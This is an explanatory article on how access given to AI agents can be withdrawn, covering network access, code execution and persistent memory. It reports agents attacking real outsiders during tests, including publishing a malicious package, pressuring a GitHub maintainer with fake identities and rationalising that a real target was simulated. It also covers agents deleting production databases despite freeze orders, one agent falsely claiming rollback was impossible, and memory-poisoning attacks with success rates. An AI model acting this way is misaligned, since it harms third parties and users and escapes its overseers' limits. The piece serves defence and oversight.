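In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, expecting the fictional company's machines to install it. The package ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's automated security removed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that it was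 still in a simulation.

In the remaining run, an internal test model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the machine was real. Anthropic notes that this was the newest of the three models, but that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different scenarios, so their behavior could have differed because of the evidence each one saw.

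Six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not the rate at which Claude attacks outsiders when the network is open, because the total covers many kinds of test and Anthropic has not said how many of the runs had a live connection.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed within a month. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's aims match what its developers intend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still cites poor operational security but adds two problems with the models themselves. The models interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later explanation fits the Opus 4.7 runs better, since a false prompt can't fully explain why the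 model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

### Access given on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and have what a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs.

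In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It invented several identities, used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier posts when challenged. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to an AISI diagram that Willison reproduces.

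AISI's security team noticed on 28 July, when one of the agents sent data out through a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It found that no real-world harm resulted, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI states that its agents never tried to break out of their sandbox, though press coverage has tended to treat all of these incidents as escapes. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, counts at least four such disclosures in a month, including two further OpenAI incidents announced on the same day as AISI's. AISI's agents had no need to escape, because AISI had put no limits on the network at all. Willison was most surprised by that lack of limits, and found it "entirely unsurprising"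 that agents in that position attacked real targets. AISI explains that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as they improved. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told.

The way the access arose affected how soon anyone could withdraw it:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
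|---|---|---|---|
| Intended access | Packages through an intermediary | None | Unrestricted |
| How agents got more | They broke through the limits | Somebody had left the connection open | They already had it |
| Time from outside activity to detection | 8 to 19 July | April to 23 July | 25 to 28 July |
| What led to detection | A security alert | A review of old records | A security alert |

Anthropic took the longest to withdraw access because it didn't know the agents had it. AISI, which at least knew the connection existed, was the quickest, though luck may explain some of the difference. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran, and the alert came from general security monitoring. An agent that had misbehaved over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

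### What the testers changed

All three organisations have since moved towards keeping network access off unless someone justifies turning it on. OpenAI is restricting outbound traffic from its research clusters to approved destinations. High-risk work can no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached service for specific needs. Other research can use that service to fetch live pages only on a case-by-case basis. Two separate layers of network control enforce these limits, so a single failure shouldn't expose the internet to restricted work. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own limits.

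Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, as part of a security drive that began in April. It admits that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic now asks those partners to run cybersecurity tests with no connection except to the model, and follows the same practices internally. It may allow exceptions when a test needs the internet, if Anthropic and the partner can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. AISI will also require staff to actively justify internet access, while trying to keep its tests realistic.

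Anthropic's incidents happened because nobody had confirmed that the connection was off. Under the new checks, its partners should verify the configuration before every evaluation. They should also first have the model try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Finally, they should confirm that the task has a solution, because agents in all three organisations' tests looked outside the test environment when they couldn't reach the intended target or make progress with the task. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.

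Anthropic has also changed its prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access but finds that it does, it has to work out why, and it may decide that the websites it can see are fake. The new instruction still makes sense if somebody has left the connection open. Anthropic thinks clearer limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet in its own incidents, but when it announced the change it was still investigating the causes, partly by rerunning the models with targeted changes to their environment.

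A clearer instruction would do little to stop an agent that already knows it is out of bounds. In OpenAI's incident, one agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. However, OpenAI later found that running ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal harness and standing instructions could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The test changed the harness and the instructions together, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. Even at the lower rate, a company that runs thousands of tests may still see some attempts.

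These changes came with expensive pauses in training and testing. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and had restarted most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. Both companies also paused cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic has resumed them, and one of the conditions is that software monitors each run.

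OpenAI's experience in July suggests checking whether a restart comes with an explanation of what went wrong and new limits on the work. After the outage, OpenAI resumed evaluations within two days, having fixed the known flaws but without understanding why the agents had been using the service that way. After the breach, it restarted each kind of work only with new limits specific to that work. Neither company has yet published results showing whether the new limits hold against agents as capable as those that got past the old ones.

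### What can be recalled after the network is off

The connection is the easiest part of a network grant to take back. AISI did it within an hour. Finding every route is harder, because cutting an agent's direct connection achieves little if the agent can still reach the network through another service.

Stolen credentials can't be recalled, but their owners can make them useless by replacing them. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found in the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Replacement is an unusually good remedy for a disclosure, but it works only for secrets that somebody can change, and only if the owner knows they were taken. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July, so credentials taken in April could have stayed usable for three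 months.

Uploads can be only partly taken back, and usually someone else has to do it. PyPI deleted the malicious package, which prevented further installations, but 15 systems had already run it. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the people the agents had contacted. By then, later agents had already reused accounts and files left by an earlier one. Messages to real people are even harder to take back, because deleting a fake account doesn't make its targets forget what they have read.

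Copies of private data are the worst case. OpenAI can delete what its agents took from Hugging Face, but some of the data was in public repositories for a time, and deleting it there doesn't retrieve any copies strangers made. The same applies to the database rows in Anthropic's incident. Unlike a password, a customer's record or a client's travel budget can't be replaced with a new one. In Waghmare and Sufi's classes, these disclosures are all R4, however quickly the company switches off the network afterwards.

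A downloaded file or hidden instruction can stay in the agent's workspace after the agent loses network access. If the agent was in training while it had access, the model itself may also have changed, which is why OpenAI had to lock away a whole family of models. A company that only uses a finished model doesn't have this second problem.

A sensible network grant for the office assistant would be access to a list of airline websites, with download-only requests where the sites' search pages allow it. The airlines would still learn the routes and dates, because a fare search has to include them. The company could keep client budgets out of the environment in which the assistant browses, so that a hijacked request couldn't leak them.

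Keeping private data away from an agent protects only the company that owns the data. Anthropic draws this lesson from its own tests, which had looked low-risk because they contained only fictional scenarios. The agent that published the package started with no real secrets to leak, but the 15 systems that ran its code belonged to outsiders who had no part in the test.

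## Code execution

The office assistant can add up forty receipts by writing and running a short script. If a company allows this, the assistant can also use a script to delete the folder of receipts, read a password saved in another folder, or start a program that keeps running after the sum is done.

### Actions that nobody listed

When an assistant has only fixed tools, such as one that files expense claims and one that moves meetings, the company can read the list of tools and know what the assistant can do. A tool for running commands is also a single item on that list, but the assistant chooses which commands to run.

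In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers depend on. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, nobody had given the agent a tool for deleting databases (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent used its command line to find a credential in a file and write its own request to the hosting provider.

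Developers can try to limit code execution by listing the commands an agent may run without asking. This works for commands that do only one thing, but Python and Node run any program the agent writes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls rules that allow them "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every command.

Waghmare and Sufi's classes don't solve this, because software can't always tell what a program will do before it runs. It is easier to limit which files the program can open, which credentials it can reach and which systems it can connect to. Permission to run code can therefore range from nearly harmless to very dangerous, depending on the setting.

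### What stays after the session

| Setting | What disappears | What stays | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway container | Files, running programs and scheduled jobs inside it, once somebody deletes it | Anything the agent sent out, saved to attached storage or created on an outside service | The attached storage; the outside services' records |
| Project folder on a user's computer | Little or nothing | Edited files, background programs, and any jobs or keys the agent saved outside the folder | Version control; the computer's lists of running programs and scheduled jobs; the places where it stores keys |
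| Production server | Only the agent's connection | Everything, including new accounts and keys that may work from elsewhere | The cloud provider's activity log and its lists of accounts, keys and resources |

A container is a sandbox that a company can create for one task and then delete. OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in containers that can't reach the user's own computer. A container would suit the receipts well, since the company could copy them in, take the finished spreadsheet out and delete the rest without searching it.

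Some containers leave data behind when they are deleted. OpenAI's example container for running Codex on a developer's own machine keeps the command history and Codex's settings in storage that outlasts the container. OpenAI also warns that if a developer switches off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's credentials. Deleting the container would not undo the theft, so someone would have to replace the credentials.

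Ending a session on a user's own computer deletes almost nothing. Git lists the changed files in the project folder, except those it is set to ignore. By default, Codex can also write to the computer's temporary folders, which Git doesn't track. A web server the agent started for a test may still be running, and the user has to find it in the list of running programs.

Of the things an agent leaves behind, users are most likely to miss edited code. A sandbox confines only the commands the agent runs. If the agent changes a project's test script and the developer later runs it in an ordinary terminal, the script has all of the developer's access.

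An agent that runs code on a user's computer usually has very wide access to it. Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, points out that desktop operating systems have no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few files containing keys. Separate user accounts would provide a boundary, but people do all their work in one. Alpert prefers cloud environments and suggests that companies give agents their own credentials, with fewer permissions than the user has.

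Separate credentials also help a company find what an agent has left on a production server, because the provider's log then distinguishes the agent's actions from the staff's. A scheduled job the agent set up keeps running after the session ends, and an account or key it created may keep working after the company withdraws the agent's own credential. Codex can log each tool call and whether a person or a setting approved it, but OpenAI leaves this logging off by default, so a company has to turn it on before an incident to have a record of it.

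### Three deleted databases

Removing leftovers is itself a risky job to give an agent. In February 2026, an agent cleaning up duplicate cloud resources destroyed the live course platform of DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. Its owner, Grigorev, describes the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a "state file", which Grigorev had left on his old computer when he changed machines. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran Terraform to set up a second website, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began building them again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

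During the clean-up, Grigorev copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live platform. It then suggested a simpler method, the command "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this seemed logical and let the command run. It deleted the servers, the network and a database holding two and a half years of students' work, along with the database's automatic snapshots.

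Amazon Web Services, the hosting company, still had a snapshot that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. To get help quickly, Grigorev had upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to the bill. The second website put the first at risk only because the two shared a setup, which Claude had advised against and which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The PocketOS agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, it found a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found, which Crane had created for adding and removing web domains but which also worked for deleting volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the volume's backups too.

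Crane restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars whose bookings no longer existed, so Crane spent the day helping rental firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. The hosting company, Railway, had recovered the missing data by Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery came within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive contacting Crane.

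Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface, and that Railway keeps further copies offsite in case of disaster. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, saying that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, a token with access to the whole account was in a file that the agent could read.

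In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, a platform for building apps by describing them, deleted data belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had been building an app for nine days without realising that Replit used a single database for both development and live data, which gave the agent direct access to the live records. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles during a freeze, when Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing, eleven times in capital letters.

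The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. This was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature, and SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to it.

Replit has since separated the two databases and now says that its agent cannot modify the production one. However, the agent's changes can still reach it indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies any changes in the development database's structure to the production database. If the agent deleted a column while experimenting, publishing deletes that column from the live data too.

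Instructions did not protect SaaStr or PocketOS, whose agent also had a rule against running destructive commands unless asked. Both agents later wrote apologies that the press quoted at length, but these are weak evidence about the causes, because a model composes such explanations only afterwards, when someone asks. Replit's agent was even wrong about whether its own platform had a rollback feature.

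All three owners got their data back, but other cases ended worse. SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had confused a production database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work. These cases became public because somebody lost data or nearly did, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents delete data.

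Ordinary files on a personal computer can be harder to recover than a hosted database, because no provider holds a second copy unless the user has arranged one. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database describes how Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, tried to create a folder in July 2025 and didn't detect that the command had failed. It then moved a user's files one after another into the nonexistent folder, and the moves overwrote all but one of them. Attempts to undo this reportedly failed.

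In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that another Google agent, Antigravity, deleted personal folders through the command line, which bypasses the Recycle Bin. The agent advised the user to turn the computer off at once, before Windows wrote new data over the deleted files.

An agent can delete files outside the folder it is working in. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A command that clears out a project can follow such a link and delete files stored elsewhere.

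### Snapshots and delayed deletion

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Taking one before a destructive command used to mean copying everything, which is slow for a large database. Newer databases keep their recent history and can return to any point in it. Neon, which supplies databases to Replit, says that when a user previews an earlier version of an app, the database creates a branch, which points to the data as it stood at the time of that version without copying it all. The preview reads from and writes to the branch, so the production database is unaffected and the user can check the old version before deciding whether to restore it.

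A snapshot is no use if the agent can delete it too. Grigorev lost his automatic snapshots because the request to Amazon that deleted the database also covered them. He now keeps further backups that Terraform doesn't control, and has turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's settings. An agent with enough access could still switch the protection off, but that would take a separate step.

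Snapshots also omit later changes. Grigorev's ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at about 11 p.m., so the latest one could not have included the work students submitted in the 21 hours between. Continuous history avoids this gap but covers only a limited period. Replit's *Data recovery* lists seven days of history for production databases on its cheaper Core plan and 28 on its Pro and Teams plans. If an agent corrupts a few rows and nobody notices for a month, the last good version may be gone.

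Replit warns that rolling back an app removes every change made after the chosen point, including good ones. Rolling forward again restores the bad changes along with the good. Waghmare and Sufi ran into the same problem when they restored whole files that a colleague had since edited. A restored copy may also bring back a scheduled job or key that the agent had planted before the snapshot, which somebody then has to remove again.

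Restoring a database from a snapshot doesn't undo what happened outside it. While PocketOS was running on an old copy of its database, its newest customers had no accounts there, but the payment company was still billing them. Restoring the missing data would bring back the accounts, but it wouldn't undo the Saturday morning that the rental firms had spent without bookings.

Owners often discover these problems only when they need the backup. Grigorev had never tested a full restore before the deletion. Now an automatic process builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query to check that the database works. The process then stops the database but keeps it until the next night's copy is ready, so there is always a recent replacement.

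Delaying deletion is simpler, because nobody has to remember to make a copy. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing it permanently, and the customer could cancel during that time. But deletion requests from other programs, such as the one PocketOS's agent sent, took effect immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to those requests and to the backups. The delay would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to undo if somebody had noticed within two days. It doesn't protect against a command that overwrites data without deleting the volume.

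### The limits that coding agents ship with

OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen different defaults for their coding agents. OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on a sandbox that the operating system enforces. By default, Codex can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, but it has no network access. It must ask before it edits files elsewhere. Even inside the project, it can't write to the folder that holds Git's history or the one that holds its own settings. This protects the record a user would need to undo its edits, and stops the agent from loosening its own limits.

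Codex also checks whether Git or a similar system is tracking the project. If so, it recommends the mode that allows editing. If not, it recommends a read-only mode, in which the agent needs approval to make edits or run commands. The starting level of access therefore depends partly on whether the user could undo a mistake.

Users can turn off the approval requests and keep the sandbox, so the agent does what it can within the sandbox's limits without asking. They can also turn off both, with an option that OpenAI labels dangerous and doesn't recommend. OpenAI's sample configuration for companies permits only the read-only and project-folder modes, which rules out that option.

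As recently as March 2026, Claude Code relied on people to approve every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It also had an optional sandbox, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began replacing those requests with "auto mode" as the default on its individual and team plans. A second AI system, a classifier, now checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. In late October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps, so the change would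 also affect people who don't write software.

Codex has a similar reviewer that users can turn on, but it checks only actions that would need approval anyway, such as leaving the sandbox. It doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox. Neither the sandbox nor the reviewer would stop Codex from deleting every unsaved draft in the project folder.

### How carefully users read approval requests

Anthropic changed its default because it found that users accepted 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work, so they seem to read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands.

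In a later, more direct test, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

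The testers might have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, or less careful because they had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Anthropic also ran the study itself, in support of a product change it wanted to make. Even so, a tester would have to be several times more attentive outside the test to match the classifier.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

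Many users had already stopped reviewing commands individually. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Alpert finds it unnerving to let agents run commands freely but admits to usually pressing "approve" when asked. Without a classifier, commands run by the agents of users like these would often go unchecked.

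The classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study, and Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice fits the finding about plans, since a person who makes only a few decisions may think more about each one.

Reviewing a command attentively isn't always enough, though. Grigorev considered the agent's proposal to run "terraform destroy" and found it reasonable, but nothing in the proposal showed that the state file had changed. Terraform can list everything it is about to delete, and Grigorev now reads that list before each change and runs the command without the agent.

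## Persistent memory

Suppose a traveller tells the office assistant in March that a knee injury makes aisle seats easier, and in June the assistant books an aisle seat without asking. The model does not retain the March conversation, so software had to store the information then and add it to the prompt in June.

Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two separate options for taking this access back. Pausing memory stops Claude from using its memories or making new ones, but keeps the existing ones. Resetting memory deletes them permanently. How much a reset removes depends on where else the same information is stored, which varies with the system's design.

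### How agents remember

The simplest design saves individual facts. OpenAI began testing it in February 2024 and launched it that April. OpenAI gave the model a tool called "bio", and whatever the model wrote to it appeared in the prompt of later conversations (Willison, 2024, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*). Users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. They could also read the saved notes in their settings and delete any of them. OpenAI warned from the start, in an announcement also titled *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), that deleting a chat did not erase the memories made from it.

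OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports two weaknesses in saved facts. ChatGPT usually needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", before it saved anything. Saved facts also went out of date, so ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user had flown home.

A second design searches past conversations when needed, instead of selecting in advance what to save. When a user on a paid Claude plan asks to continue an earlier discussion, the model searches the old chats and adds what it finds to the current one. The search appears on screen as a tool call, with links to the chats it used. A search inside a project, a separate workspace for related chats and files, can't reach conversations outside that project.

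In the third design, software writes a profile of the user in the background. OpenAI introduced this in April 2025, when ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats as well as the saved list. A process that OpenAI calls dreaming goes through many conversations and works out what to remember without being asked. At first it only supplemented the saved list. In June 2026 OpenAI released a much more capable version as the basis for ChatGPT's memory, after cutting the computing needed to serve free users by a factor of about five. The new version revises memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

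The background profile is harder to inspect than a list of notes. Users can correct or dismiss what they see on a summary page, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the summary may omit some details. ChatGPT can also show which chats, files or emails contributed to a response, but it doesn't show every factor. Where the option is available, users can switch back to the older itemised list.

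Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's chats, rewritten automatically every 24 hours. In 2026 Anthropic moved most users to a design in which Claude saves individual topics during the conversation. Users can open, edit or delete each topic.

Coding agents often use a fourth design, which keeps memory in ordinary files. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads two kinds of memory file at the start of every session. One contains the user's standing instructions, and the other contains the agent's own notes on things like build commands and the user's corrections. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes. The user can read and delete both kinds like any other file.

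| Design | What the software stores | When the model sees it | What the user can see and delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts | Short notes | In later conversations | Each note |
| Search over past chats | Nothing beyond the chats | When the model runs a search | The search, its results and the chats |
| Background profile | A changing synthesis of many chats | When the software judges it relevant | A summary that may be incomplete |
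| Agent's own files | Notes and instructions | At the start of a session, up to a size limit | The whole file |

Products combine these designs. Anthropic's service for hosting other companies' agents stores memories as files. In May 2026, Anthropic added a scheduled process, also called dreaming, that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memories (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026).

In all four designs, a rule stored in memory limits the agent no more reliably than a rule in the prompt. Claude treats its memory files as context, and Anthropic advises developers who need to block an action to use a check that runs before the tool call.

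### Deleting a memory

Suppose the traveller later wants the assistant to forget the knee injury. In ChatGPT, they would have to delete the saved memory and the chat where the injury first came up, then remove any mention of the injury from the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

Several ChatGPT settings are less thorough than they sound. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, but leaves the source in place. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it on again. Disconnecting a mailbox stops ChatGPT from reading it, but any email text already quoted in a conversation stays there.

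Users also have to know that a memory exists before they can ask for it to be deleted. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between sessions, cites an audit of 2,050 real memory entries, which found that the systems had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

Deletion fails mainly because of derived data. The assistant may have turned the remark about the knee into a seating preference, a line in the traveller's profile and a reusable procedure for booking trips. The original may also survive in logs, stored prompts and embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to search text by meaning. To delete everything, the software needs a record of which data came from which. Ding and colleagues point out that summarising often destroys this information, because the summary keeps a fact without its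 source.

Tests suggest that memory systems handle such dependencies badly. In a benchmark by Jung and colleagues that the survey describes, systems succeeded on only 3% of the tasks where a change to one entry should have altered others. Some systems give old memories less weight in searches instead of explicitly deleting them, but these memories remain in the store and the right query can still retrieve them.

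Anthropic's change of design shows that developers choose how much a deletion removes. Under Claude's old system, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the summary within 24 hours. Under the new one, topics saved from a conversation remain until the user deletes them separately. This keeps useful memories when old chats expire, but a user who deletes a sensitive chat may wrongly assume that its contents are also gone from Claude's memory. If an organisation's owner turns memory off, Anthropic immediately and permanently deletes every member's memories.

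Even a complete deletion can take time. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information drawn from those chats for deletion within 30 days. Backups can add to the delay in any system, because a copy made before the deletion still contains the memory until that copy is overwritten or deleted.

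A legal hold, a duty to preserve possible evidence, can override a user's deletion request. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased.

Information used in training is the hardest to remove. OpenAI may train models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It doesn't train on content from business accounts by default. Turning the setting off doesn't remove what an existing model has already learned. Somebody can delete the database row that stores the knee injury, but training on that information spreads its influence across the model's weights, leaving no separate record to delete.

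Machine unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model, but it is difficult to verify that they have worked. Ding and colleagues cite work by Spohn and colleagues in which rephrased prompts recovered a concept that a model had supposedly unlearned. The dependable alternative is to stop using the model, as OpenAI did with the research models that had learned from unauthorised internet access, but no company would do that to remove information about one traveller's knee.

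Developers can avoid some of these problems by not storing the information. Claude doesn't save health details or other sensitive topics unless the user opts in, and it never saves government ID numbers or financial account numbers, even on request. These rules apply only to memory, so the details would still be in the chat.

### Instructions that wait in memory

An ordinary prompt injection has to be in front of the agent when it acts, but with persistent memory, the agent can save the injected instruction and follow it later. Suppose the assistant reads a hotel's website in March and finds a hidden instruction to remember that the company sends copies of all receipts to a certain address for checking. The assistant saves this as a company rule. In April, the company switches off web access. In May, an employee asks the assistant to file an expense claim, the harness loads the supposed rule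 along with other memories, and the assistant emails the receipts to the attacker.

Switching off the web in April stopped the assistant from reading the page again, but the instruction was already in its memory, and the assistant acted on it through the mailbox, which was still connected. The instruction had also become harder to recognise, because in March the model could identify the text as coming from a website, but by May it looked like something the company had told it. This interaction between web access and memory helps explain why OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025 with memory switched off.

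*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on six models. The researchers hid malicious text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and asked the assistant to process them. The text was meant to make the assistant store a false memory about the user. Some false memories concerned preferences or beliefs, and others concerned actions, such as where to upload the user's files. The researchers then started a new session without the document to see whether the software would retrieve the memory and whether the model would act on it.

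| Model | False preferences or beliefs stored | False memories about actions stored | Acted on in a related task, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The last column covers only false memories about actions, which the software retrieved in at least 94% of related tasks but no more than 18% of unrelated ones. A false rule about receipts would therefore probably be retrieved when somebody files expenses, but probably not when somebody books a meeting room. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all the stages, the attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model.

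Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false memories mostly by refusing to store them. When a false memory about actions was stored anyway, the model acted on it in 60% of related tasks. So a model's caution while reading a document doesn't fully carry over to what it later finds in its own memory.

The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. The researchers had one model write the malicious text and another criticise its failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents. A simpler attack, disguised as a user's review, planted false preferences in GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time, but worked 79% of the time on DeepSeek V4-Pro. The researchers also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. This shows that the method works on real products, but not how often, because they chose only attacks that had already succeeded.

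*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of an agent's memory design by running two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model. In 3,240 test cases, 34% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 67% of those on Hermes wrote the attacker's instruction to memory. Stored instructions influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Combining the two stages, roughly 5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 43% of those on Hermes would have succeeded.

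Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. These features made Hermes easier to attack, but they would also help it remember a user's preference for an aisle seat without being asked.

Some attacks contain no instruction. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a network guide describes entering a password on a certain website as standard procedure. The site belongs to the attacker, but the sentence looks like ordinary company policy, so the agent may save it. The best of four filters designed to catch prompt injections detected 84% of attacks with explicit signals, such as "remember this", but only about 43% of those without. Retraining or adapting the filters for memory attacks didn't solve the problem.

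How an agent stores information also matters. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that attacks corrupted their memory in 55% to 67% of cases. Agents that stored whole passages of text were the most vulnerable, and those that split passages into separate facts were less so. Attacks that arrived through tools or other agents worked more often than those in the user's input.

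None of these figures estimates how often attackers succeed in everyday use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that an earlier attack with a success rate above 95% had been tested mostly in idealised conditions. The newer experiments are more realistic in some ways, but for email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the malicious text directly, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

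### Undoing what a memory caused

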